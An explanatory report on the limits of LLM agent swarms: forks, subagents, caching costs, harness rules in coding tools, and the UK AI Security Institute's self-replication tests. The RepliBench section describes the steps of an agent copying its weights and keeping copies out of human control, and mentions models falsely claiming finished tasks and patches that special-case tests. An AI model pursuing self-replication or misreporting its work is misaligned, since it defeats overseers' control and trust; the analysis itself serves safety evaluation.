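# Why LLM agents cannot simply fork themselves into swarms that check and advance each other's work

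## What it means for an agent to fork, and what a swarm has to do

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text, a small piece at a time. Its behaviour comes from its weights, the billions of numbers that its developers set during training and that do not change with use. An agent is an LLM that ordinary software runs in a loop. The software gives the model a task, carries out the actions the model specifies in its output (opening a file, running a command, searching the web) and feeds back the results until the task ends. A swarm is many agents working on one task at the same time.

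One set of weights can serve many conversations at once. So if an agent repairs one bug well, it seems we could run any number of equally good copies without hiring or training anyone. Why doesn't the agent fork into a thousand copies that divide up a year's work, check one another's results and finish within days?

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) write in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, "Agents can now renew and fork themselves, splitting into two versions". In their account, an agent with a hard task can start copies of itself, give them subtasks and recombine the results, and any copy that gets stuck can start a group of its own. Their essay is about how societies of agents might be organised and includes no experiment on forking. They are roughly right about what software now permits, but whether the copies get more done than the original would have depends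 a good deal on what exactly gets copied.

### The loop, and where copies differ

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes each step of the loop that runs OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The software around the model, called the harness, assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to, the current working folder and finally the user's request. The server turns this text into tokens, integers that each stand for a word or part of one, and the model produces new tokens in reply. The reply is either a final answer or a request to use a tool. For a tool request, the harness runs the tool, adds the output to the end of the prompt and queries the model again.

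A model's context is the text it can read at a given moment. Every model has a maximum context size, called the context window, which includes both input and output. An agent that makes hundreds of tool calls can fill this window. Codex then compacts the conversation by replacing the history with a shorter substitute.

In Codex each request is also stateless: the harness sends the whole conversation again every time, and the server does not have to remember the previous request. An agent, between one step and the next, is therefore little more than a growing document and a program that keeps submitting it. (The files it has changed are elsewhere, which will matter.)

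This makes it possible to say precisely how two copies can differ. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token,

p(next token | tokens so far; weights),

and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The weights are the same for every copy. That leaves the context, the tools and the luck of the draw. Two copies with identical contexts will part ways as soon as they draw different tokens, since from then on each is continuing a different document. But they start from the same probabilities. If the model strongly favours a wrong repair when it reads a certain piece of code, most of the copies will propose that repair, and a further copy that reviews the result brings the same weights to the same code. Mistakes that copies make together because they share weights, prompts or context are correlated errors, and they are the main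 reason why a thousand copies are not worth a thousand independent opinions.

### Three acts that go by the name of forking

An agent's mildest option is to start a fresh subagent. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, already had a tool for this when Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) surveyed such systems. The first agent writes a brief, and the harness opens a new conversation that contains the brief and usually nothing else from the first agent's history. If the first agent spent an hour finding out that the obvious explanation of a bug is wrong, but leaves this out of the brief, the subagent may well repeat the work.

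A fork, in the strict sense used from here on, is a copy of the running agent's context. The new agent starts with the whole conversation so far and continues it in another direction. It inherits the hour of learning and every mistaken conclusion in the transcript.

A fork can take less computation than its length suggests, because model providers can cache a prompt. They keep the computation already done on a stretch of text and reuse it when a later request begins with the same text. Bolin stresses that only an exact match from the beginning counts. He describes this rule for a single continuing conversation, but it applies to forks too. Ten forks of one long context could share the cached work if each new instruction goes at the end. A fork with a different set of tools loses the match, because the list of tools is near the beginning of the prompt.

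A fork copies the agent's conversation but nothing outside it, such as the files the agent is working on. If ten forks edit the same folder, each starts with the same memory of its files, and that memory goes out of date as the other nine make changes.

The most drastic act is self-replication, in which an agent copies its model's weights to other hardware and runs the model there. This takes access to the weights, a machine able to run them and the skill to set it up. The UK AI Security Institute has tests for self-replication. An ordinary swarm needs none of this. The Codex harness runs on the user's own computer and sends its requests to a model that is usually somewhere else, so a user could start a hundred Codex agents without copying any weights. Much of the alarm and much of the optimism about agents that "copy themselves" comes from confusing this act with the other two.

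### Thirty thousand agents at a time

Fresh subagents, at least, are routine, and so is running agents in parallel on a very large scale. The best public figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released in September 2026. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* and The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI* report that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* puts the number at "over 30,000".

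So the premise that agents cannot multiply is out of date. But the figure counts agents running at the same moment and does not show how many of them shared a task. Thousands of employees, each with a handful of unconnected assistants, would produce the same total. The agents also did not work entirely on their own. Mint reports that Claude "leads" in 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, meaning that it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises, and that it does not work with full autonomy in any measured area.

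It is still unclear how much the parallel copies add. In the weeks after OpenAI put 10,000 agents on one famous mathematical problem, the newsletter Understanding AI reviewed the evidence and leaned towards the view that swarms mostly save time, because a smaller team given longer often reaches the same result. It also reported one counterexample, from an experiment by Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley, in which a team finished a task that a solo agent never finished.

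Economists measure how much faster a job gets done with more workers using the parallel exponent, λ, where N workers finish N^λ times as fast as one. The lower λ is, the more the workers get in each other's way. A hundred agents are a hundred times as fast as one if λ is 1, but only ten times as fast if λ is 0.5. In the second case, each agent works for a tenth of the time one agent would need alone, so the job takes ten times as much labour in total. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, puts λ between 0.5 and 0.7 for swarms of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which Understanding AI notes is about what economists find for human teams. Finding where the speed is lost requires looking at the work itself, because λ measures only the overall effect.

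### Ten agents and one broken program

Suppose an online shop's billing program fails thirty of its automated tests, which are short programs that each run part of the code and compare the result with the right answer. The owner starts ten agents to repair it. Besides the repairs, the agents have four jobs to do as a group.

The agents must **divide** the work, and a sensible split requires a diagnosis, which is a large part of the task. Suppose each agent takes three of the thirty failing tests, and twelve of those thirty fail because of a single function that misreads dates. At least four agents will then repair the same few lines, each in its own way, and nobody could have known this from the list of failures. Often one agent, the orchestrator, reads the code first, assigns the parts and later combines the results.

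When a task splits cleanly, dividing it among agents can greatly reduce the number of tokens sent. Suppose the whole repair takes 100 tool calls, each adding 1,000 tokens to the conversation. A single agent that resends its history with each call sends 1,000 tokens, then 2,000, and so on up to 100,000, for a total of about 5 million. Ten agents making ten calls each send about 550,000 in total. Caching avoids most of the single agent's repeated computation, but the long history still has to be held in memory. Epoch AI makes the same point about an agent that does five separate subtasks in a row and still has the first four in its context during the fifth. The calculation favors the ten agents by assuming that they need no briefing and never have to read the same file twice. Epoch AI concedes that large gains come only where the parts need little shared context, and that nobody knows what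 fraction of tasks meet this condition, though it expects most economically relevant ones to do so.

Then the agents must **communicate**. The one that finds the date function should tell the others before they patch around it. The harness has to supply a channel for this, and the agents have to make good use of the messages they receive. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that current agents work efficiently when they treat another agent as a tool, with a defined request and a defined result, but struggle when they treat it as a long-lived peer with its own goals and no clear hierarchy. Our ten repairers can work as tools if the orchestrator's brief was right, but they need to work as peers if it was wrong.

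They must **check** the repairs. A verifier is whatever decides whether a piece of work is correct. The billing program has an unusually good one in its tests, which don't rely on the model's judgement, though a patch can still pass by special-casing the test without fixing the fault. Without tests, the verifier has to be either another copy of the model, whose errors are correlated with the first copy's, or a person. Agents can quickly produce more work than people have time to check. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August interactive agents at the company worked six times as many hours as employees, and that even non-technical staff would need half their working week just to read everything their agents produced. Checking that output is harder than reading it. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents.

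Last, they must **combine** the results. Ten patches that each pass their own three tests can fail as a set. Two may change the same line, which version-control software will catch. Two patches can also clash without changing the same lines, as when one agent changes the date function to return universal time while another writes an invoice routine that expects local time. Epoch AI mentions the usual workaround for coding agents, which is to give each its own working copy of the files or to keep them to separate files. Separate copies stop agents from overwriting each other, but they delay the discovery of a clash until the merge, when the agents involved may no longer be running.

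Some systems give every agent the whole task instead of dividing it. This raises coverage, the chance that at least one attempt is correct, and combining the attempts only requires choosing one. But success then depends on checking them well enough to identify a correct one.

### Capability, design and cost

A swarm can fail at one of these jobs for quite different reasons, and the remedies have little in common. This report uses three words to distinguish the causes.

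A **capability** limit is one where the model fails even with permission and money. If no agent can work out that the twelve failures share one cause, however long it looks, better messaging between agents will not help.

A **design** limit arises when the harness or the training does not provide something a swarm needs. If the harness has no way for one subagent to message another, the discovery about dates stays with the subagent that made it, and the model is not at fault. Fixed roles are also a design limit. In the version of Anthropic's Claude Research that Epoch AI examined in 2025, a prompt specified which kinds of subagent existed and how many to start. Epoch AI expected such scripts to give way to models that had learned in training when to split and into how many subagents.

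A **cost** limit applies when a method works but is not worth its price. Claude Research beat a single agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's own research evaluation, but it used 3.75 times as many tokens as the single agent and about 15 times as many as an ordinary chat. Epoch AI attributes many gains of this kind to the extra tokens. A team may still be worth buying if the answer is valuable enough, but it is unclear from this result whether teamwork achieved anything that one agent could not have achieved with the same number of tokens. Testing that requires giving the team and the single agent the same total token budget.

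Capability limits and design limits are hard to tell apart in one important case. Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI, has explained that earlier reasoning models had learned to reason alone, and that messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning. To a customer who connected ten copies, this would have looked like a lack of capability. By the definitions above it is a design limit, because the models' training did not prepare them to work with other agents. OpenAI has since trained models alongside other agents, with messaging tools and shared objectives. But according to Understanding AI, Brown attributed the improvement mainly to the models becoming more general and more powerful. If he is right, some of what looks like missing training in older systems was missing capability, and a harness that failed with last year's model may be worth trying again with this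 year's.

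## Forks and subagents in commercial coding tools

Claude Code can fork in the strict sense, and Codex apparently does something close to it. Both also start fresh subagents. Rules in the harness determine how freely they can do either, and Anthropic and OpenAI have changed those rules more than once.

### Who may start another agent

In Claude Code, users can request a subagent by name, but Claude can also start one on its own. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* explains that each type of subagent has a short description, and that Claude delegates a task when it matches that description. Claude can also start forks on its own, because the setting that permits this is now on by default.

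Codex delegates less readily. According to OpenAI, it delegates when the user, a project's instruction file or a skill (a reusable set of instructions) calls for it. The model can delegate without such a request only on the Ultra setting, which uses the most reasoning.

| Rule | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Nesting | Three layers below the main conversation by default; forks cannot fork | One layer by default earlier in 2026; OpenAI's current list of settings has no depth limit |
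| Running at once | 20 by default, with no cap on the total per session | Six by default earlier in 2026; Codex now picks the number unless the user sets it |
| Permissions | Subagents usually take the main conversation's mode | Subagents take the parent's approval settings and its sandbox (the limits on what an agent can reach) |
| Spending | Subagents use up the same allowance as the main conversation | Subagents can share one token budget |

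OpenAI chose the old one-layer default mostly to limit resource use. An earlier version of its *Subagents* rules warned that deeper nesting could turn a broad instruction into "repeated fan-out", which takes more tokens, time and local computing power, and that a cap on simultaneous agents would not remove this risk. For example, if every agent starts ten others, three layers contain 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 agents. A cap of 20 at once spreads them over a longer period, but every agent that runs still has to be paid for.

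Anthropic used to forbid nesting altogether. The site claudefa.st quotes its earlier documentation, where the stated reason was to prevent "infinite nesting".

Coding tools control permissions more strictly than delegation. In Claude Code, a subagent can skip permission prompts entirely only if the main conversation does, and no message from another agent counts as the user's approval. When a background subagent needs permission, the request appears in the user's main session, so one person may have to answer requests from twenty agents. Codex also brings such requests to the user, but in an unattended run the action fails and the parent agent receives an error. Anthropic's harness also adds a notice to each subagent's report saying that instructions inside it carry no authority from the user. The subagent may have picked up such instructions from a web page or file that nobody reviewed.

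Subagents in Claude Code can also message each other. A subagent that has the messaging tool starts with a list of the other named agents in the session, but the list omits any agent named later. In the billing example, the repairer that found the faulty date function could warn the agents on its list, but the list would not include any that started afterwards.

*Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets* (Vaughan, 2026) describes an optional Codex token budget that counts the input and output tokens of every subagent and aborts the turn when it runs out. A second post, *The Responses API Multi-Agent Beta* (Vaughan, 2026), puts the same setting in a different part of the configuration file, and OpenAI's own list of subagent settings omits it, so I would treat the details as provisional.

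### What happens when a conversation forks

Suppose an agent is working on the billing program and its conversation has reached 100,000 tokens. The user or the agent then starts a fork to write new tests. Claude Code adds the new task to the end of the existing conversation and sends it all to the same model, with the same general instructions and tools. The fork then runs its own loop. Its tool calls stay out of the parent's conversation, which receives only the final result.

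The server does not have to process the 100,000 tokens again. An LLM passes text through a stack of layers, and in each layer it computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. To process a later token, it also computes a third list, the query, compares it with the keys of all the earlier tokens, and draws most heavily on the values whose keys match best. A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so text added at the end leaves them unchanged. The server can therefore store them in a key-value cache and reuse them. The prompt caching described earlier is the commercial form of this cache.

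The same dependence explains why cached prompts must match exactly. If one word near the beginning changes, the keys and values of every later token change too. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching*, each model also has its own cache, which makes sense because different weights produce different keys and values. That is probably why forks stay on their parent's model even when a user has forced all other subagents onto a cheaper one.

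The forks diverge at the first token of the new task. Up to that point, ten forks have identical keys and values, so a server can hold one set for all of them. Each fork needs its own keys and values from that token on.

How much memory this takes follows from the shape of the model:

cache size = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number × tokens

The 2 is there because each token has both a key and a value. A layer keeps several such pairs for each token, one per key-value head, and the head dimension is the length of each list. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from 2024 with a conventional design, has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head dimension of 128. At 2 bytes per number, that gives

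2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes per token,

or about 33 gigabytes for the 100,000-token conversation. The weights of the model take up about 140 gigabytes at the same precision, so one long conversation needs almost a quarter as much memory as the model itself. Some newer open-weight models, DeepSeek's among them, compress the keys and values, and the formula would overstate their caches.

If each of ten forks then adds 10,000 tokens of its own, they would need 360 gigabytes with separate caches but only 66 with one shared beginning, half of it for the shared part. Sharing saves a smaller fraction of the memory as the forks go on working, because the tokens each one adds can't be shared.

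Cached text also expires. According to Anthropic, Claude Code by default keeps cached text from fork and subagent requests for five minutes after its last use. If a fork waits longer than that for a slow test run, the user may have to pay full price for text the server had already processed.

### What ten forks cost

Vaughan gives the list price of GPT-5.6 Sol as $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, with a 90% discount that brings cached input to $0.50 per million. The table applies the input prices to the first request of each new agent. It leaves out output, the short instruction at the end of each fork and any charge for writing to the cache.

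| Ten new agents | Input tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Forks of a 100,000-token context, full price | 1,000,000 | $5.00 |
| The same forks with cached input | 1,000,000 | $0.50 |
| Fresh subagents with 2,000-token briefs | 20,000 | $0.10 |

Caching cuts the cost of the forks to a tenth, and the fresh subagents cost a fifth of that. The 90% saving in the title of finisky's blog post, *How Forked Sub-Agents Share Prompt Cache for 90% Savings*, applies only to the shared beginning of the prompt, and is measured against processing it again at full price, not against giving a fresh subagent a short brief.

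Besides its brief, though, a fresh subagent usually loads project instructions and has to open files that the parent has already read. One user's account, autokaam's *Claude Code Subagents in Practice*, reports that nineteen fresh subagents took in around 50,000 tokens each, about 950,000 in total, and hit a usage cap partway through. If each of our ten subagents also took in 50,000 tokens, loading them would cost $2.50, compared with $0.50 for the forks.

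Even this comparison covers only the start. Because the history goes out again with every request, each fork pays about $0.05 per request for the 100,000 tokens it inherited. A fresh subagent that loads 50,000 tokens pays $0.25 for them once and then $0.025 per request. After n requests the totals are

fork: 0.05n  fresh subagent: 0.25 + 0.025(n − 1)

The fork and the subagent cost the same after nine requests, $0.45 each. Beyond that the fork is more expensive, and many coding tasks take far more than nine steps. But if the subagent needs everything the parent knew, loading the full 100,000 tokens costs $0.50 and each later request costs $0.05, so the fork stays $0.45 cheaper however long they both run. This is why the condition matters in Anthropic's claim that a fork costs less than a fresh subagent "for tasks that need the same context".

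Codex users seem to have copied long conversations into many subagents by accident. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Sub Agents are Fully Hydrating Parents Context*, one user compared two similar overnight runs on GPT-5.6 Sol's Ultra setting. The run that started 360 subagents from an old, long conversation had 2.6 times the usage of the run that started 352 from a new one. Another user had Codex inspect its own source code and reported that new subagents receive the parent's retained history by default, minus reasoning and records of tool calls. The parent can instead choose to pass on no history or only the last few turns. The two runs were not a controlled comparison, and OpenAI has not confirmed either user's findings in its documentation, but a default of this kind would produce the higher usage described. It might also lose part of the cache discount if the removed records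 left gaps early in the history.

### Continuing work and reviewing it

The choice between a fork and a fresh subagent depends on price and on what information the new agent should have.

Anthropic advises developers to put any file paths, error messages and decisions that a fresh subagent needs into its brief, since the parent passes on nothing else. The subagent also gets the project's standing instructions and usually a summary of recent code changes. It doesn't get the record of the parent's earlier work, which a fork inherits automatically. Anthropic recommends forks when a subagent would need too much background, or for trying several approaches from the same starting point.

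Forks are poorly suited to review. In *Forking*, Friedman first recommended them for the second round of a review. His workflow has three or more agents approve a plan before Claude writes any code, and fresh reviewers in the second round needed the plan and background again. He later withdrew the advice, explaining that a forked reviewer starts with Claude's conclusions and so agrees with Claude before it has looked at anything. He now reserves forks for work such as carrying out a finished design or applying one pattern to more files.

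Friedman cites his own experience rather than error rates, but I still think he is right, because the mechanism makes any other result unlikely. A forked reviewer has the same weights as the agent it is checking and almost the same tokens in its context, including every argument that the repair is correct. A fresh reviewer also has the same weights, so it can still make correlated errors, but its context doesn't include a long argument for the wrong answer.

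A reviewer loses less from that independence than most subagents do. To review the billing repair, it needs the requirements, the changed code and a way to run the tests. It does not need to know how the repair came about, and a brief can deliberately leave that out. The choice between forks and subagents is harder when trying several repairs at once. Ten forks save ten investigations if the parent's diagnosis is right, but if the parent has identified the wrong function, all ten start from the same mistake.

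OpenAI recommends subagents for a different reason. They keep clutter out of the main conversation by returning summaries. OpenAI's documentation warns of "context pollution", where test logs and search results bury the useful information in a conversation, and of a gradual decline in performance as less relevant text accumulates. If the forum users are right about Codex's default, however, subagents protect only the parent from this problem, because they start with much of the parent's clutter.

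### Anthropic's research system

The best-known figures for what such a team gains come from Claude Research, which Anthropic described in June 2025. According to Epoch AI, it coordinates several instances of Claude 4 in fixed roles, which include searching and handling citations. The 90.2% gain cited earlier, which came with heavy token use, was over a single Claude Opus 4 agent. Running searches in parallel cut research time by up to 90% on complex queries.

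The system had an easier job than a team of programmers because its agents looked things up, and none of them changed anything that the others depended on. Combining their work meant reading several reports and writing one, whereas ten agents repairing the billing program can undo each other's changes. The gain may therefore be weak evidence about coding. For Codex, OpenAI currently advises starting with parallel agents that mostly read, for exploration, testing and summaries. It advises more care when several agents edit code at once, because they can conflict and need more coordination.

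At least one coding tool, Anthropic's Claude Code, has since become less rigid. Its model decides when to delegate and how many subagents to start, up to the cap, and subagents can now divide their own tasks further. In Anthropic's example, a reviewer starts a separate verifier for each problem it finds. Fixed roles remain, however. Claude Code has built-in agents for exploring, planning and general work, and Codex has an explorer, a worker and a general fallback. Epoch AI's forecast that models would take over these choices from their designers has partly come true.

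### Which limits are settings

Users can change many of the numbers in the table of rules in a minute. In Claude Code, one setting controls how many layers deep subagents can be nested, and another accepts any positive whole number as the limit on simultaneous agents. In Codex, the code change *Add configurable agent spawn depth (#12251)* replaced a fixed depth limit with a setting. Anthropic first banned nested subagents and later allowed them. None of these limits reflected something the model was unable to do.

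Anthropic does not allow forks to fork, and it gives users no setting to change this. According to brewpirate's *How Subagents Work*, the harness searches the inherited history for the standard text that marks a fork and rejects the request if that text is present. A developer with access to the harness could delete the check. Anthropic gives no reason for the rule, but cost may be part of the reason, since a fork of a fork carries the history of both the first fork and the original agent.

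These are design limits, and OpenAI has mainly cited cost and predictability as reasons for its own. Removing the limits would leave several problems unsolved.

The most familiar problem is sharing files. Claude Code can give a fork or a subagent its own copy of the project, but someone still has to merge the copies. Limited context is another problem. A fork of a long conversation starts with much of its window already full, so its harness will have to compact the history sooner. The parent's window fills later, as results come back. A hundred subagents that each return 2,000 tokens add 200,000 tokens to the parent's context, twice the length of the conversation in the example above. Shorter reports would fit, but they would leave out details that the parent may need when two results contradict each other. Anthropic warns that returned results can use up context, and suggests separate sessions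 for work that does not fit in one window. Those sessions can pass findings to one another, but an agent then has to decide which findings are worth passing on.

Writing a good brief is even harder, because the parent must know what the subagent will need. In an investigation, that often becomes clear only after the subagent has started. A fork avoids this problem by copying the parent's whole context, but every request it makes must then include that context.

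## Copying the model itself: the UK AI Security Institute's self-replication tests

To replicate itself, an agent would have to copy its own weights, and most agents in commercial products have no access to them.

### Hosted models and downloadable ones

A Codex agent on a laptop, for example, exchanges only text with the data centre that holds its weights. If the agent copied every file on the laptop to a second machine, that machine would have the agent's tools and history but not its model. The second machine could still run another agent by sending the same conversation to the same service, provided it had a valid account. The provider bills for each new session and can refuse it, whatever limits the harness sets on subagents.

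Open-weight models are different because anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own servers instead of the company's cloud. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, the French company Mistral AI released the weights of its largest model for download on 29 October 2026. A few weeks earlier, Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique* reported that the company would monitor access through its own service and automatically block malicious requests. Pierre Stock, a Mistral vice-president, told the outlet that cutting off access becomes much harder once copies of the weights are all over the internet. He meant this as a selling point for customers who fear losing a supplier, but the same difficulty worries people about an agent that could replicate itself.

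For an agent running on such a model, getting the weights is just a download. Finding somewhere to run them is much harder.

### The hardware for one copy

Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) gives the model's size as 1.05 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. Stored at one byte each, they take up

1.05 trillion × 1 byte = 1.05 terabytes, or 1,050 gigabytes.

A server can answer at a useful speed only if the weights are in the fast memory attached to its processing chips. NVIDIA's *H200 GPU* lists 141 gigabytes of this memory per chip, and NVIDIA's *DGX H200* describes a server with eight of these chips, or 8 × 141 = 1,128 gigabytes in total. The model therefore fits, with 78 gigabytes to spare.

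That remainder has to hold the key-value cache of every conversation, along with the server's working data. At the rate calculated earlier for Llama 3.1 70B, 327,680 bytes per token, 78 gigabytes would hold about 238,000 tokens, enough for two conversations of 100,000 tokens and part of a third. Mistral's model may well need less memory per token, but its context window is a million tokens, and a single conversation of that length would need 328 gigabytes at the Llama rate.

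The fit is tighter when the model is larger or the operator rounds the weights less coarsely. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512* describes the previous model, which at one byte per parameter also runs on a single eight-chip H200 server and leaves far more memory free.

| Model | Bytes per parameter | Weights | Left over from 1,128 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 1 | 675 GB | 453 GB |
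| Mistral Large 4 | 2 | 2,100 GB | Does not fit |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1 | 1,050 GB | 78 GB |
| Mistral Large 4 | 0.5 | 525 GB | 603 GB |

The half-byte figures are slightly too low, because compressed formats also store some scaling numbers. Rounding this coarsely can also make the model less accurate. The alternative is a bigger server, and NVIDIA's *HGX Platform* lists newer machines with 1.4 and 2.1 terabytes of memory.

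A copy of Mistral Large 4 needs memory for all of the model's parameters, even though it uses only about 52 billion of them at a time. The model is a mixture of experts, a network with many specialised parts of which only a few work on any one token. According to news.at, each token uses four experts out of 128, plus one that is always active. This greatly reduces the computation per token, but it doesn't reduce the memory needed in the same way, because the next token may need four different experts and the server has to keep all 128 ready.

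An H200 server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts. Ten copies of the model would need ten servers, with 80 chips in total, and about 100 kilowatts. Before a copy could start work, its server would have to receive a terabyte of weights, which takes two hours and twenty minutes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

### The cost of one more session

Suppose instead that someone starts another session on a model that is already running. The weights are already in memory. At each step, the chips read the weights they need and can use each read to process tokens from many conversations. The new session adds its own key-value cache and its share of the computation.

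Mistral's prices for its hosted version give an idea of what this costs the customer. The first section described a repair with 100 tool calls that each add 1,000 tokens, in which a single agent sends about 5 million tokens, nearly all of them repeats. Assume that the cache catches every repeat and that the model writes 20,000 tokens itself:

- new input: 0.1 million tokens × $0.70 per million = $0.07
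- cached input: 4.95 million × $0.07 per million = $0.35
- output: 0.02 million × $2.10 per million = $0.04

The session costs about 46 cents, so ten would cost less than five dollars. An agent with a working account would therefore have no economic reason to copy its own model just to get help with a repair. It might have a reason if the provider refused to serve it, and safety researchers have this case in mind when they test for self-replication.

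### What RepliBench measures

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models. Its researchers built a set of tests for self-replication in 2025, which AISI's *RepliBench* describes. They began with the end result, an agent that copies itself across the internet without human help, and worked backwards to what it would have to be able to do. They arrived at four broad capabilities:

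- obtaining the model's weights
- obtaining money or computing power
- setting up a working copy on new machines
- keeping that copy running, and out of human control, for a long time.

The researchers divided these further into 20 families of tasks. (The post gives the number of tasks as 65 in one place and 86 in another.) One family is close to a small-scale version of full self-replication. An agent has to set up a copy of itself on another machine in a closed network, and the test then checks whether the copy can do the same. All the tests ran in sealed environments, with simulated versions of outside services where possible.

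AISI tested seven frontier models. The best of them scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 of the 20 when only the hardest variant of each counted. The measure was pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds, which is the same thing as coverage over ten tries. This is a generous measure. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

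pass@10 = 1 − (1 − p)^10,

and this reaches 50% when p is only about 6.7%. A model could therefore pass the 50% mark on a family of tasks that it fails fourteen times out of fifteen.

The models did best on tasks with a clear interface, such as renting a suitable machine from a cloud provider. They struggled to obtain weights from behind realistic defences and to set up copies that kept running reliably. They failed completely at a simulated identity check like those banks use, though AISI expected this to get easier because better image generators had come out after the tests.

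Some failures were unrelated to ability. AISI observed models that claimed to have finished a task without taking any action, and others that refused to continue after noticing that the environment was simulated. A developer who takes a low score as proof of inability could therefore be wrong, because the model may have been unwilling to do the task.

### From under 5% to over 60%

Later in 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared models over time on 11 of the 20 evaluations, a subset that covered all four capabilities. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models succeeded more than 60% of the time by summer 2025. These rates are averages over repeated runs, so they are not directly comparable with the pass@10 results.

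The five best models were still good at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, and still much weaker at setting up a copy and keeping it running. AISI judged that models were "unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions", where an agent would have to complete several actions in sequence without anyone noticing. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score would not show that a model could replicate itself or would try to. At the time, AISI had no evidence of a model trying to replicate itself unprompted.

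Developers have released much stronger models since summer 2025, so these figures are better read as a minimum for what current models can do.

### Why 60% on the parts is not 60% on the whole

If self-replication takes four steps in a row, the chance of completing it is the product of four probabilities, each one assuming that the earlier steps have gone well:

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄

Suppose that every step succeeds 60% of the time. The whole chain then succeeds 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.13 of the time, or about one time in eight. But AISI's results were uneven, and that makes things worse for the agent. Take two early steps at 90% and two late ones at 40% and 20%. The average is still 60%, yet the product is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.065, half of what it was. (These numbers are invented. AISI did not estimate the chance for the whole chain.)

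This calculation assumes one attempt per step, but agents can try again. If the agent in the uneven example had ten independent attempts at each step, its chance on the weakest step would rise from 20% to 89%, and its chance of completing the chain from 6.5% to about 89%. Retrying helps this much only if the agent notices each failure and failing does no harm. Both may be true in a sandbox. Outside it, a botched attempt can get an account closed or alert someone who shuts down the whole operation. Whether failures have consequences therefore matters about as much to the result as the component scores do, and we can learn little about it from testing separate components in simplified settings.

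The component scores are still useful. If AISI's breakdown is right, a model that cannot complete the full set of tasks probably cannot replicate itself, though completing them all does not prove that it can. A developer can therefore use failures on the tasks to argue that a model is unlikely to self-replicate, as long as those failures reflect a real lack of ability. The scores also show which step is holding a model back, and so which safeguards matter most. Supplying that step, for example by lending the agent a verified account, would raise its chance of success far more than helping with a step it could already do.

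They also give some warning of sudden change. If the success rate of each of the four steps rose from 60% to 90%, a factor of 1.5, the success rate of the whole chain would rise from 13% to 66%, a factor of five. Someone who tested only the whole chain would see almost no success for years and then a steep rise.

The warning may be short for models that anyone can download. In 2025, AISI estimated that the best open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. The eight-month estimate came from tests that include long tasks for agents, which are closer to self-replication than ordinary benchmarks. An agent running on an open model can also obtain the model's weights without breaking into anything.

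### What this means for a swarm

A model that scored zero on every RepliBench task could still run as a thousand agents. It would need only a harness that starts sessions and a provider willing to serve them. When a provider has too many sessions for one server, ordinary software loads the same model onto another without involving any agent.

Even an agent with its own server would be better off starting a second session there than making a second copy of the model. Another copy would help only once the first server ran out of memory or became too slow. With Mistral Large 4 on eight H200 chips, that could happen after a few long conversations. But the agent would then need more hardware, and it couldn't pay for that just by knowing how to copy itself.

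Self-replication also would not make the agents better at working together. Ten copies on ten servers have the same weights as ten sessions on one server, so they would duplicate repairs and approve each other's mistakes just as often.

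## One agent against a team on the same token budget

Claude Research used far more tokens than the single agent it beat, so a fairer test of teamwork gives both sides the same budget. Researchers at Google and MIT ran such a test in 2025 and have since extended it to six sets of tasks. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

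- **Independent** agents work alone, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote.
- A **centralised** team has an orchestrator that assigns the parts and checks what comes back, while the workers exchange no messages.
- In a **decentralised** team, every agent debates with every other agent over several rounds until they settle on an answer.
- A **hybrid** team has an orchestrator and also lets the workers message each other.

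They ran each arrangement on nine models: three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5. (Sonnet 3.7 missed the last two sets of tasks because Anthropic had retired it.) That makes 260 combinations of model, arrangement and task set. Prompts and tools were the same throughout. Each team member got fewer steps, so the team's total matched the single agent's, and an attempt used 4,800 reasoning tokens on average.

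The table gives the single agent's average success rate and the relative change with two of the team designs.

| Task set | Single agent | Centralised | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (analysing companies) | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Workbench (office tasks with 16 tools) | 62.9% | −1.2% | −11% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding facts across websites) | 31.8% | +0.2% | −35% |
| PlanCraft (making items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −50.3% | −70.0% |
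| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 52.2% | −3.1% | −14.9% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |

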